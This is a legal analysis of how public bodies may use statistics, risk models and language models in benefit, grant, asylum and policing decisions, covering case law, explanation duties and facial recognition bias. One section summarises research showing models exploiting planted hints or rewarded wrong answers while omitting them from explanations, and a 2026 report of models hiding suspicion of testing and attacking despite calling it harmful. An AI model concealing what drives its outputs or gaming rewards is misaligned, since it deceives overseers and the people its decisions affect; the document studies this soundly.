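The three factors favour human checks in the example of the 670 flagged claims. If each check costs $50, checking them all costs $33,500. If the checks clear 450 of the 490 people with valid claims, the agency pays about $74 for each person it saves from wrongly losing a benefit. The Supreme Court said that deciding such cases involves more than weighing costs against claimants' interests, but an agency that skipped such a cheap safeguard would struggle to defend its procedure.

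In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the US Supreme Court accepted general facts as part of the decision itself in one person's case. Carmen Campbell, a 52-year-old hotel maid, applied for disability benefits because of a back condition and high blood pressure. A judge in the benefits system found that she could no longer work as a maid but could do light work. To decide whether suitable jobs existed, he used a published grid that combined physical ability, age, education and work experience. According to the grid, there were enough such jobs, so he refused the benefit.

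The court upheld the use of the grid. The number of jobs in the national economy is the same for every claimant, so the government could settle it once in a general rule. Until 1978 the government had relied on expert witnesses in individual hearings, and critics said that these witnesses treated similar claimants inconsistently. But officials still had to assess Campbell's own abilities from evidence at her hearing, and claimants could show that the grid did not fit them.

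An agency could make a similar argument for a model that estimated how many light jobs were available, but *Heckler* would not justify a model that used other maids' records to estimate how much weight Campbell could lift. The court also relied on the fact that the government had made the grid through a public process in which people could challenge its accuracy, a protection that an unpublished model would lack.

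Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for older people, goes further and uses statistics to calculate healthcare providers' debts. *Extrapolation*, a guide by the Medicare contractor Noridian, describes how auditors review a sample of a provider's claims and apply the error rate to the rest. In *John Balko & Associates, Inc. v. Sebelius* (2012), a federal court case in Pennsylvania, the auditors had sampled 81 of 5,445 patients.

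Suppose auditors review 100 of a clinic's 5,000 claims and find an average overpayment of $40. They estimate that the clinic owes $200,000, without knowing which of the other 4,900 claims were wrong. If the overpayments have a standard deviation of $60, the 95 per cent range for the total is roughly $140,000 to $260,000. A cautious agency would demand an amount near the bottom of that range.

According to CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, providers have objected that sampling deprives them of due process and that the law requires case-by-case review. CMS ruled that sampling "only creates a presumption of validity" about the amount overpaid, as quoted in a decision published by HHS, the US health department. The provider may then challenge the sample or the method, as one did with its own statistical expert at a 2009 hearing that HHS describes. Under the U.S. Code, the contractors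 who audit providers may extrapolate from a sample only if the provider's error rate is high or sustained, or if documented efforts to teach the provider correct billing have failed. But providers cannot ask a court to review the government's finding of a high or sustained error rate, according to *Gentiva Healthcare Corporation v. Sebelius*, published by Justia.

This method is easier to justify for a clinic than for benefit claimants. The auditors sample the clinic's own claims, and the clinic owes the total, so an overestimate on one claim can cancel out an underestimate on another. If an agency charged each of 5,000 claimants the average overpayment of $40, the total might be right, but people who owed nothing would each lose $40. Robodebt's income averaging had a similar fault, since a false debt was unfair to the person charged even if someone else owed more.

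### Unfair systems in English law

English courts have also considered when the risk of error makes a whole system unlawful. In the 2004 *Refugee Legal Centre* case, about a scheme for deciding asylum claims in three days, the Court of Appeal accepted that no system could be free of risk, but said that "the risk of unfairness must be reduced to an acceptable minimum". The court upheld the scheme because officials could allow more time for complicated cases.

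In *The Lord Chancellor v Detention Action* (2015), the Court of Appeal considered fast-track rules for asylum appeals by people in detention. Detainees had two working days to appeal, compared with 14 days under the ordinary rules, and the hearing normally followed within about a week. In that time, a lawyer might have to take a statement from a detained client, get documents translated and find an expert witness. The court held that the rules were structurally unfair and quashed them.

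The judges looked at the full run of cases and asked whether the system could respond when a case needed more time. They required more than a few bad decisions to find a system unlawful. They also quoted factors much like those in *Mathews*, but said the factors did not carry equal weight, because administrative convenience could not justify unfairness.

The UK Supreme Court's *R (A) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2021) made such challenges to policies harder. A convicted sex offender had challenged guidance to the police on when to tell members of the public about a person's history of child sex offences. He argued that it did not explain clearly enough when officers had to let that person comment first. The court rejected his claim and held, following the 1980s case *Gillick*, that a policy is unlawful if it "sanctions, positively approves or encourages" unlawful conduct.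 A policy can also be unlawful if it claims to give a full account of the law but is misleading.

The UK Supreme Court held that the test of a policy's lawfulness "is not a statistical test", and that courts were poorly equipped to apply one. It objected that the phrase "unacceptable risk" provided no criterion for deciding which risks were unacceptable. It also wanted a test that judges could apply as soon as the government published a policy, before there were statistics on the results. Knight and Moffett (2021), barristers at chambers that acted for the government in the case, note that the decision overruled a long line of Court of Appeal authority.

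The wording of instructions to staff is therefore very important for a public body in England that uses AI. If the body instructs officers to treat a flag as proof of fraud, and the law requires them to consider the evidence, the guidance is unlawful even if the system is right 99 per cent of the time. Guidance to treat a flag as a reason to ask for documents could be lawful even if most flags are wrong.

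The test works less well for a trained model, which has no written rule that judges can compare with the law. They would need a behavioural evaluation, the kind of statistical exercise the Supreme Court wanted to avoid.

A related judgment, *BF (Eritrea)*, shows why the court was reluctant to choose an acceptable rate. It concerned guidance for immigration officers on deciding whether asylum seekers were under 18. The Court of Appeal had wanted officers to treat people as children if they appeared to be under 23 or 25, which would have reduced the risk of detaining children as adults. 39 Essex Chambers' *R(BF(Eritrea)) v Secretary of State for the Home Department [2021] UKSC 38* reports that the Supreme Court objected because officers would then wrongly identify many adults as children. The court thought that Parliament had already chosen how to balance these errors. Changing the threshold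 of a risk model involves the same kind of choice.

Statistics are still relevant to some challenges to policies under English law. A policy must not create a significant risk of torture or inhuman treatment, or a real risk of preventing people from going to court. In the *UNISON* case, the Supreme Court struck down fees for employment tribunals after figures showed a very sharp fall in claims. People can still challenge unfair treatment in their own cases, even if the policy is lawful.

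But someone whose case went through an unlawful system does not automatically win. UK Human Rights Blog's *Supreme Court considers asylum claim decided under quashed fast track rules* (2021) describes the case of TN, a Vietnamese asylum seeker who had lost an appeal under the fast track. The Supreme Court held that the unlawfulness of the rules was not enough to set the decision aside. It did not presume that her hearing had been fair or unfair, and she had to show that the faults in the rules had made it unfair.

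This can be hard on claimants, who may lack the evidence to prove what went wrong. But if a system's high risk of unfairness does not prove that TN's hearing was unfair, a public body should not be able to claim that a low error rate proves somebody else's was fair.

### When a rate can count against a person

The American and English cases suggest that a public body can use an error rate to choose a procedure or decide which files to check first. Even then, it may have to justify checking one group more often than another, as the Dutch tax authority found. If the law authorises it, the body may also use a rate to raise a rebuttable presumption, treating something as true unless the person provides evidence against it.

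A presumption is fair only if people have a realistic chance of disproving it. Suppose the agency presumes that all 670 flagged claims are wrongful and gives people a month to send documents. If 30 per cent of the 490 people with valid claims miss the letter or cannot find the documents, the agency will wrongly find against 147 of them. Even if it also finds against all 180 people with wrongful claims, 45 per cent of its findings against people will be false. A healthcare business usually has billing records and can hire a statistician, but a parent who has moved house may not know there is anything to dispute.

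None of these cases allows an agency to prove that a particular claimant broke the rules just by showing that most similar people did. *Heckler* accepted general evidence about jobs but required individual evidence about the claimant. Medicare's presumption concerns the total a provider owes and rests on a sample of that provider's own claims.

A legislature could change what officials have to establish. For example, if it made benefits depend on average annual income, officials would have to establish that average. Constitutional and human rights law might still limit such a rule, but the agency would not have to treat a statistic as proof of some other fact.

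Without such a law, the agency in the first example could still defend a letter telling a flagged claimant that the system had selected the claim for checking, that about a quarter of selected claims turn out to be wrongful, and that no one had yet decided whether this one was. The agency should also explain in the letter what needs checking and which documents would settle the matter.

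## Can a model's own explanation serve as the reasons for a decision?

When an agency checks a flagged claim and refuses it, the law often requires it to tell the claimant why. A language model can write that explanation, citing facts from the file and sections of the Act, but the explanation may have little to do with why the system recommended refusal. An explanation is called faithful if it reflects what actually produced the model's output, and experiments have repeatedly found models' explanations to be unfaithful. Whether this matters in law depends on the purpose of giving reasons and on who made the decision.

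### What the law requires of reasons

Under the Supreme Court of Canada's *Vavilov* judgment (2019), a public body shows that its decision is reasonable mainly through the reasons it gives. A reviewing court reads those reasons alongside the file and asks whether they lead logically from the evidence and the law to the result. A good justification is not enough if the decision-maker never gave it. If the reasons have a fundamental gap, the court ordinarily should not fill it with its own reasons. The Federal Court has applied the same standard to visa refusals prepared with the Chinook tool.

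Reasons can be short, but UK courts require them to be intelligible and adequate, so that the reader can see how the decision-maker resolved the main points in dispute. The courts are wary of reasons added later. In *Ermakov* (1996), Westminster City Council refused to house a family that had left Greece, and wrote that it was not satisfied they had suffered harassment there. After the family sued, an officer gave a different reason, which was that they could reasonably have stayed in their home even if their account was true. The Court of Appeal quashed the decision. It would accept later evidence to clarify the original reasons, but not to replace them.

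Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the EU's own institutions to give reasons for their decisions. They must state those reasons clearly, normally at the same time as the decision, and if they gave none, they usually cannot correct this by explaining themselves in court. German law is more lenient and lets national authorities supply missing reasons while a case is before the administrative courts.

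In the United States, a court may uphold a federal agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave for it. The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), in which a financial regulator had stopped a company's managers from profiting from shares they bought during its reorganisation. The Supreme Court set the decision aside because the legal principles the regulator cited did not support it. The regulator then reached the same result for reasons based on its own experience, and the court upheld it in 1947. In *State Farm* (1983), the court added that an agency must examine the relevant data and explain its choice satisfactorily. The agency in that case had scrapped a rule requiring cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, without considering whether to require airbags alone.

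These courts distrust reasons written after a decision, because they may not be the reasons it was made. A lawyer defending a decision looks for the best available argument, whether or not anyone thought of it at the time. Claimants also have to choose whether to appeal before they see late reasons. And an official who must write reasons before deciding may notice in time that the evidence is too weak.

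### Three different explanations

"Explanation" can mean at least three things. In Denmark, a parent who cares at home for a child with a "serious, chronic or long-term illness" can claim compensation for lost earnings. Suppose a municipality used a model to assess these claims and refused one.

| What it explains | Example | Duty it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| How the system works in general | "The model was trained on our past decisions and recommends an outcome, which a caseworker reviews." | Accountability |
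| Which factors moved this output | "The recommendation would have been different if the doctor's letter had mentioned hospital stays." | Equal treatment, procedural fairness and the duty to weigh only relevant considerations |
| The legal grounds for this decision | "The medical evidence shows that your child should recover within weeks, so the illness is not serious or long-term." | Duty to give reasons |

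The parent needs to know the legal grounds for the decision in order to appeal, and a mathematical account of the model would not supply them. Danish law requires the explanation to be truthful and to cover the important elements of the case.

But a letter can state valid legal grounds and still leave out what influenced the recommendation. If the family's address influenced the model's output, the parent will not learn this from a paragraph about medical evidence. A municipality that wants to show equal treatment therefore has to find out which factors affected the output, and it cannot do this by asking the model for a better explanation.

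### What experiments have found

The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), a study of reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint and once with a hint pointing to a particular answer. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. Another put the answer in the data accompanying the question.

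The researchers then looked at the cases in which a model changed its answer to match the hint. The hint had very probably affected those answers, so a faithful explanation would have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Claude's unfaithful explanations were longer on average than its faithful ones, so a detailed explanation is not necessarily true.

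A second experiment used six training environments that rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers marked by a hint. The model learned to exploit the hints on more than 99 per cent of questions, but in five of the six environments it mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time. It sometimes wrote an elaborate argument for the wrong answer instead.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), an earlier study by Turpin, Michael and colleagues, is closer to the work of a public body because it concerned stereotypes. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 ambiguous stories about two people from different social groups, with weak evidence about each, and then swapped the evidence between them. A model that relied on the evidence should have changed its answer. Instead, the models sometimes kept choosing the person who fitted a stereotype, citing the evidence when it supported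 that choice and playing it down when it did not. The researchers also steered the models towards wrong answers, for example by making "A" the correct option in every worked example. Of the 426 explanations they reviewed for answers that followed such cues, one mentioned the cue.

Unfaithful explanations also occur without planted cues. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a plausible justification each time. This happened in 13 per cent of pairs for GPT-4o mini and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering.

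The rates differ so widely partly because the experiments measure different things. The 25 per cent figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet covers only cases where a hint changed its answer, so it does not mean that three quarters of the model's explanations are false. Models are also less likely to leave out a factor when using it takes several steps. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint experiment with hints that the models had to work out. The models nearly always wrote down that they were using them. This is reassuring about factors that require calculation, but less so about nationality or a surname, which can influence a model's answer without any such steps.

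In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues compared a model's explanation with its internal calculations. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found that one set of calculations estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. The model answered correctly, but when asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one, which it had not used.

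These models are now old, but the gap between what models do and what they write remains in newer, much more capable ones. In the 2026 tests, Claude Mythos Preview often suspected it was being tested without writing this down, and Mythos 5 attacked even when it called the attack harmful in its own answers. Neither test concerned benefit decisions, so an agency needs its own evidence.

A department could get some evidence of whether its model's explanations are faithful by changing one fact at a time. Suppose it takes 1,000 closed visa files and runs the model on each one ten times with the original nationality and ten times with another, to allow for chance variation. In 30 files, the usual recommendation switches from approval to refusal. All 30 draft refusals cite insufficient savings, and none mentions nationality. The department now knows that nationality affects the recommendation in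 about 3 per cent of these files and that the explanations omit it. It still can't assume that the explanations for the other 970 are faithful, since the model might have been influenced by an employer's name or a spelling mistake.

### "These are the reasons"

An agency that sends a claimant a model's explanation with the words "these are the reasons" could be making any of three claims. The first is that the stated grounds justify the decision, which a lawyer can check against the file and the statute whether or not the explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning. The second is that an officer decided on those grounds, which depends on what the officer did. The third is that the system recommended refusal on those grounds. The experiments undermine this third claim, because the model's own text is poor evidence of why it recommended refusal.

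If a model decides a case without an official, only the last meaning can describe how the decision came about. The model's text may contain excellent legal grounds, but the agency cannot honestly say that the decision rested on them. The problem is worse when a risk score determines the outcome and the agency asks a language model to justify it. The language model has no access to what produced the score, so it can only construct a justification after the fact.

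An agency can avoid this by using ordinary software to make the decision and a language model only to explain it. For example, the software could apply fixed rules, record that the applicant's savings were €2,000 below the minimum, and pass that ground to the model to put into plain words. Staff can then compare each letter with the recorded ground, and the explanation is faithful if the letter states that ground correctly.

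### Human reasons can be reconstructions too

People also give explanations that do not reflect what influenced them. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty per cent picked the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. None gave position as the reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice. An official may likewise refuse a claim because they dislike the applicant's manner, yet sincerely write that the documents were inadequate.

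Courts generally do not investigate an official's mental process. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the US Supreme Court held that a cabinet secretary should not have had to testify about how he reached a decision. Judges instead assess the reasons given, together with the evidence. On this view, it would be inconsistent to demand more from a model, and a claimant has everything needed for an appeal if the model's reasons are sound in law and supported by the file.

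This is a good answer to the claim that the duty to give reasons requires an agency to explain the model's inner workings. It is less convincing as a defence of unfaithful explanations, because the courts' restraint has limits. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed it was contrived. Courts also look behind stated reasons when a claimant produces evidence of discrimination or bad faith.

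Unlike a model, an official takes responsibility for the reasons, and a claimant's lawyer can sometimes question the official about them. A model's hidden bias about a surname may also affect every file in the country, not just the files one official handles. Because an agency can test for this bias by rerunning the model with the surname changed, it has less excuse for not knowing about it than it would with an official's hidden dislike.

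### The humanities grants case

In May 2026, Judge McMahon of a federal court in New York ruled in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* on grant terminations for which ChatGPT had written rationales. In April 2025, the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US agency that funds work in subjects such as history and literature, had terminated more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. The ruling describes how employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit in the Executive Office of the President, ran the process.

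President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), as far as the law allowed. NEH staff rated each grant's connection to DEI and related subjects as low, medium, high or not applicable. Justin Fox of DOGE then looked for more grants to cancel among those that staff had rated "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each project and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer in under 120 characters, starting with "Yes" or "No" and then giving a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

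| Project | Answer | ChatGPT's rationale |
|---|---|---|
| History of how the plastics industry changed city building codes | Yes | The industry influenced officials to favour plastics |
| Digitising historical books with movable flaps | Yes | "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts" |
| Documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction | Yes | The event "significantly impacted Black civil rights" |
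| Discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences | Yes | Recognising them is "in line with the principles of DEI" |
| Discussions of war literature with veterans and a West Texas community | No | "This initiative focuses on veterans" |

The prompt made the rationales unreliable as evidence of how ChatGPT classified the grants. A language model writes text in order, so a model told to begin with "Yes" or "No" writes its explanation after its answer. Unless the version Fox used did some hidden reasoning first, the explanation could not have contributed to the classification. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that the user wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and had supplied them. This is plausible, but the opinion describes no test of it. Fox could easily have tested it by defining DEI and asking about the same projects in neutral words.

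Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales and did not think AI was suitable for choosing grants to terminate. On 1 April he asked DOGE to spare projects whose rationales showed no DEI component, but conceded, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff then drafted the termination letters, typed McDonald's signature and sent them from an address outside the agency. When lawyers later showed him examples of the rationales, he agreed that some made no sense, including the one about flap books.

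The letters told recipients that their grants no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, and that the agency was redirecting money to further the president's agenda. They left out the rationales, so a historian of plastics could not have known that ChatGPT had labelled the project DEI, and could not have pointed out the mistake.

In the grant recipients' lawsuit, the government first gave the court 27 documents as its record of the decision. In December 2025 McMahon held that this record was incomplete, citing *State Farm* and the rule against after-the-fact justifications. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, from which the recipients learned of the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT. A US agency that relies on a model's output should therefore expect to disclose the prompts and answers if somebody challenges the decision.

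McMahon also ruled that the government could not escape liability by "scapegoating ChatGPT". Fox had copied ChatGPT's rationales word for word into the spreadsheets that DOGE used to select grants, and had done nothing to prevent it from discriminating by race. Once the government adopts an AI system's classifications as part of its official actions, the Constitution treats them as the government's own.

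The judgment rested on three grounds. The terminations violated the First Amendment because the government had penalised viewpoints it disliked and grants it associated with the Biden administration. They violated the Fifth Amendment's equal protection guarantee because officials had used race, sex, religion and other protected characteristics to select grants. DOGE also had no legal authority to terminate NEH grants. The court did not decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute behind the *State Farm* test, so it did not rule on whether a model's explanation can be an adequate reason. It also did not prohibit agencies from using ChatGPT.

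The equal protection ruling shows how an unfaithful explanation can count against a public body without counting in its favour. McMahon treated hundreds of rationales as proof that ChatGPT had classified grants by race, sex or another protected trait. The experiments on faithfulness cast some doubt on that inference, since a model's explanation may not reveal what determined its output. But that doubt would have done little to help the government, because officials had used the rationales to select grants, and Fox testified that he agreed with some of them. Even if the rationales had been neutral, they would not have proved that the classifications were neutral.

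The court ordered the government to rescind the terminations. The government appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* describes the equal protection question as under consideration there. The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the scholarly organisations that sued, says they have a separate appeal about the closure of NEH offices and programmes.

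### European rules on explaining automated decisions

European law gives people some rights to an explanation beyond the ordinary duty to give reasons. *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, an article written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, concludes that this duty in EU law is a useful starting point but leaves several points unclear when AI informs a decision. It also finds that neither the data protection rules for EU institutions nor the draft Act filled the gaps. The EU Court of Justice has since clarified what the GDPR requires.

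In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The GDPR entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court held that the company had to explain, in an intelligible form, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Telling her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different might be enough, but sending her a complex formula would not. If the company claimed that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to a court or regulator, which would decide how much she could see.

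The case concerned a private company, but the GDPR also applies to public bodies that make solely automated decisions. The words "actually applied" amount to a requirement of faithfulness, so a language model's fluent account of its own output should not satisfy them without other evidence. An agency could provide better evidence by changing the person's data and reporting the effect on the result.

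The EU Court of Justice had already considered opaque systems in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about checking air passengers' data for signs of terrorism and serious crime. EU law required the authorities to use criteria fixed in advance. The court held that this requirement ruled out machine learning systems that could change the criteria or their weights without human intervention and review. It added that if nobody could understand why a program had flagged a passenger, the passenger might lack an effective legal remedy.

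France's Constitutional Council made a similar ruling in June 2018, when it reviewed a law allowing fully automated administrative decisions. It accepted the law on several conditions, including that the person affected could ask an official to reconsider the decision. The authority must also be able to explain to that person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the processing worked in their case. An authority therefore cannot base a decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

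A supplier might reply that its language model does not learn while in use, because its parameters stay the same until the next version. That may overcome the objection to self-learning systems in both rulings, but it doesn't satisfy the French requirement for a detailed explanation. An authority may be unable to give such an explanation for a large model, even if the model never changes.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions that officials make with AI as well as fully automated ones. It applies to most uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing eligibility for essential public benefits. If a decision based on the system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the body that used the system for an explanation. That body must explain the system's role in the procedure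 and the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 does not expressly require an authority to explain which factors influenced the system's output. An authority might comply by writing that the system ranked the application as low priority, and that an officer then examined it and refused it because a document was missing. But if the officer had simply followed the ranking, that explanation would be false. The right to an explanation also applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, and other laws can restrict it.

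### When an official can adopt a model's draft

A public body can still lawfully use a model to draft reasons if an official adopts those reasons as their own. The model then speeds up the decision but is not the basis for it, so the official has to justify the decision without having to explain how the model works. This can be true even if the official sends the draft unchanged, just as senior officials have long signed letters that junior colleagues wrote.

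The official who signs must also have the power to make the decision, which the DOGE employees lacked, and be free to reach a different one. Before the decision goes out, they must examine the evidence and the law as well as the draft, because a model can misstate a document or cite a provision that does not exist. An officer who had compared the Canadian biomedical researcher's refusal letter with her file should have noticed the invented job duties.

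A well-written draft makes this checking harder, because it is easy to agree with a complete letter, whereas an official given only a risk score has to find the grounds for a refusal. An outsider may be unable to tell whether the official considered the case or just clicked "approve". Agencies therefore need to test the tool with the staff who will use it, on the kind of decision they will make. Some researchers have suggested putting deliberate errors in some drafts and warning staff that they are there. An agency that tried this would need a reliable way to stop the errors from reaching claimants.

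Another proposal is to have a person and a model each draft a decision in the same case. A senior official who does not know which is which then chooses the better draft and finalises it. This would fairly test whether the model writes as well as a caseworker, but it would favour the more convincing draft, and an unfaithful explanation can be very convincing. The agency would still have to vary the facts in its test files to find out whether nationality or address affects what the model recommends.

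A simpler safeguard is for the official to read the file and record the decision and its main grounds in a few lines before the model turns them into a letter. The notes are evidence of the official's reasons at the time of the decision, and a reviewer can compare them with the letter to check whether the model has added anything. The agency saves less time this way, because the official has to think through the case without a draft.

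## What must officials find out about a system before relying on it?

An official can catch mistakes in a model's draft by comparing it with the file, but cannot learn from that comparison whether the system suits the work or serves some people worse than others. In English law, the duty of inquiry and the public sector equality duty may require a public body to find this out.

### From Tameside to AI

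The council in Tameside, near Manchester, had agreed to replace its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, with comprehensive schools. After a local election, the new councillors decided to keep the grammar schools, but they had little time to select pupils before the school year began. The Education Secretary doubted that they could do it in time, particularly because teachers had threatened not to cooperate. He ordered the council to carry out the original plan, using a power he could use only if the council was acting unreasonably.

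The House of Lords ruled against the minister in 1976. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, explains that Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat, but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

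Later English cases made the duty fairly easy to satisfy. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), an unsuccessful challenge over the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that it is mainly for the public body to decide what inquiries to make and how far to pursue them. A court will intervene only if no reasonable body could have thought its inquiries sufficient. The missing information must be so important that the decision is irrational without it, so showing that further inquiries would have been sensible isn't enough.

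The duty to inquire is more demanding in some settings than in others. The Court of Appeal said in *Balajigari* (2019) that the wider a body's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information. Kumar-Banerjee reads a recent immigration case, *R (AH and IS)*, as suggesting that before detaining someone, the Home Secretary must sometimes inquire further than lawyers had thought.

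Huq argues that the duty should also cover whether an AI system that materially influences a decision is suitable and reliable. How much a body must find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily officials rely on the system. The UK's new safeguards for automated decisions, which have applied since February 2026, do not cover decisions in which an official is meaningfully involved, and he sees this as a gap.

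Suppose a council uses a tool to score housing applicants' medical need, and the supplier developed it using only adults' records. An official who gives a child's score great weight without knowing this may decide irrationally, even if they read the file carefully. On Huq's argument, not knowing this fact about the tool could matter as much as not having a medical report. If the council used the tool only to sort files by date, its officials would need to know much less about it.

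Huq reports that Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on English administrative law, questions whether the usual standard is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer review where it endangers fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because the information needed for a rational decision already depends on the circumstances. A council that had asked the supplier only a few sensible questions would probably have a better chance of defending its decision under the existing standard than under Craig's.

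Both positions are arguments about what the law should require, and no English court is known to have ruled on either. The law firm Browne Jacobson gives similar practical advice, warning that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it cannot explain the origin, relevance or quality of the main inputs. One objection is that officials constantly rely on things they have not investigated, as when a housing officer accepts a doctor's letter without checking how the doctor trained. But doctors belong to a regulated profession and the officer can phone one with a question, while a newly bought scoring tool offers neither protection.

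### What South Wales Police did not know

Courts have already applied the equality duty to officials' ignorance about a system. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires British public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The Court of Appeal applied this duty to police use of live facial recognition in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020). Cameras scanned passers-by, and NEC's NeoFace Watch software compared their faces with a watchlist. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged its use on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at an arena in March 2018.

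Bridges complained that the police had never found out whether the software was biased, though he did not allege that it was. The lower court saw "an air of unreality" in this, since nobody had produced firm evidence of bias in NeoFace Watch. The Court of Appeal replied that the lower court had the order backwards. The duty exists so that an authority does not inadvertently overlook information it should consider, and an authority that lacks relevant material may have to obtain it.

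The police relied partly on a human check, in which two people, including at least one police officer, had to agree before anyone acted on a match. The court did not accept that this satisfied the equality duty, because the duty concerns the process a body follows, and because people also make mistakes when identifying strangers.

A police constable, Dominic Edgell, had reviewed 290 alerts, of which 208 were false, and saw no bias by sex or ethnicity. But 82 per cent of the alerts for women were false, compared with 66 per cent for men, partly because the software easily confused two women's faces with others. People classed as "white north European" accounted for 98.5 per cent of the false alerts. This does not rule out ethnic bias, because Edgell did not know how many people of each ethnicity had walked past without causing an alert.

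The conclusion depends on how many people in each group passed the cameras. About 205 of the false alerts concerned white people and three concerned others. If 100,000 white people and 1,500 others had passed, about 0.2 per cent of each group would have caused a false alert. If only 150 others had passed, their rate would have been 2 per cent, ten times the rate for white people. The police could not recover these figures because the system deleted almost everyone's data immediately to protect their privacy.

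The evidence from the supplier, NEC, was no better. Paul Roberts, who worked for an NEC subsidiary, said that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, but that its exact composition was commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, replied that the police could not assess bias without that information. The court did not decide between the experts. It accepted that NEC's secrecy might be understandable, but held that it did not enable the police to fulfil their own "non-delegable" duty, which they could not leave to the supplier. The police had also obtained Roberts's statement only in response to the lawsuit.

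The court concluded that the police had not done all they reasonably could. It made no difference that the deployments were part of a trial, since a trial is a good time to collect such information. Bridges also won on the ground that the police's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The court declared that the police had acted unlawfully, without finding that NeoFace Watch discriminated against anyone.

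### How much evidence is enough

In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal set no minimum sample size or maximum acceptable difference between groups. It said the equality duty does not require the impossible, but the police should have tried to satisfy themselves about bias, either directly or through independent verification. Since the police could not count the people who passed their cameras, the obvious solution was to test the system on people whose identity, sex and ethnicity the testers already knew.

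South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police later had the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, test their system. According to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), the laboratory found settings at which live recognition showed no statistically significant difference between demographic groups. Such evidence would probably have satisfied the court in *Bridges* if the police had obtained it before using the system.

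The police also need to know the software's settings. The software scores each possible match and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that Tony Mansfield, who led the laboratory's work, told MPs that the system began to show bias against Black people at low thresholds, although he believed the police did not use those thresholds. An assurance that "independent tests found no bias" would become misleading if an officer lowered the threshold.

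The main later case, the High Court's *Thompson and Carlo v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026), did not settle how much testing the equality duty requires, because the claimants brought no challenge under that duty. One claimant was Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker whom the police had stopped after the software mistook him for his brother. The court upheld the Metropolitan Police's policy under human rights law and was not persuaded, on the evidence before it, that concerns about discrimination made the policy unlawful.

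In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) calls this a missed opportunity and reports that Thompson intends to appeal. A police force cannot cite the judgment as a finding that the software treats ethnic groups equally.

The equality duty still applies after a public body learns its test results. UK police also use software made by Cognitec to compare pictures of suspects with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the software's bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold for matches, which greatly reduced the bias. But the share of searches producing a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent, and the chiefs reversed the order the following month after forces complained about losing leads.

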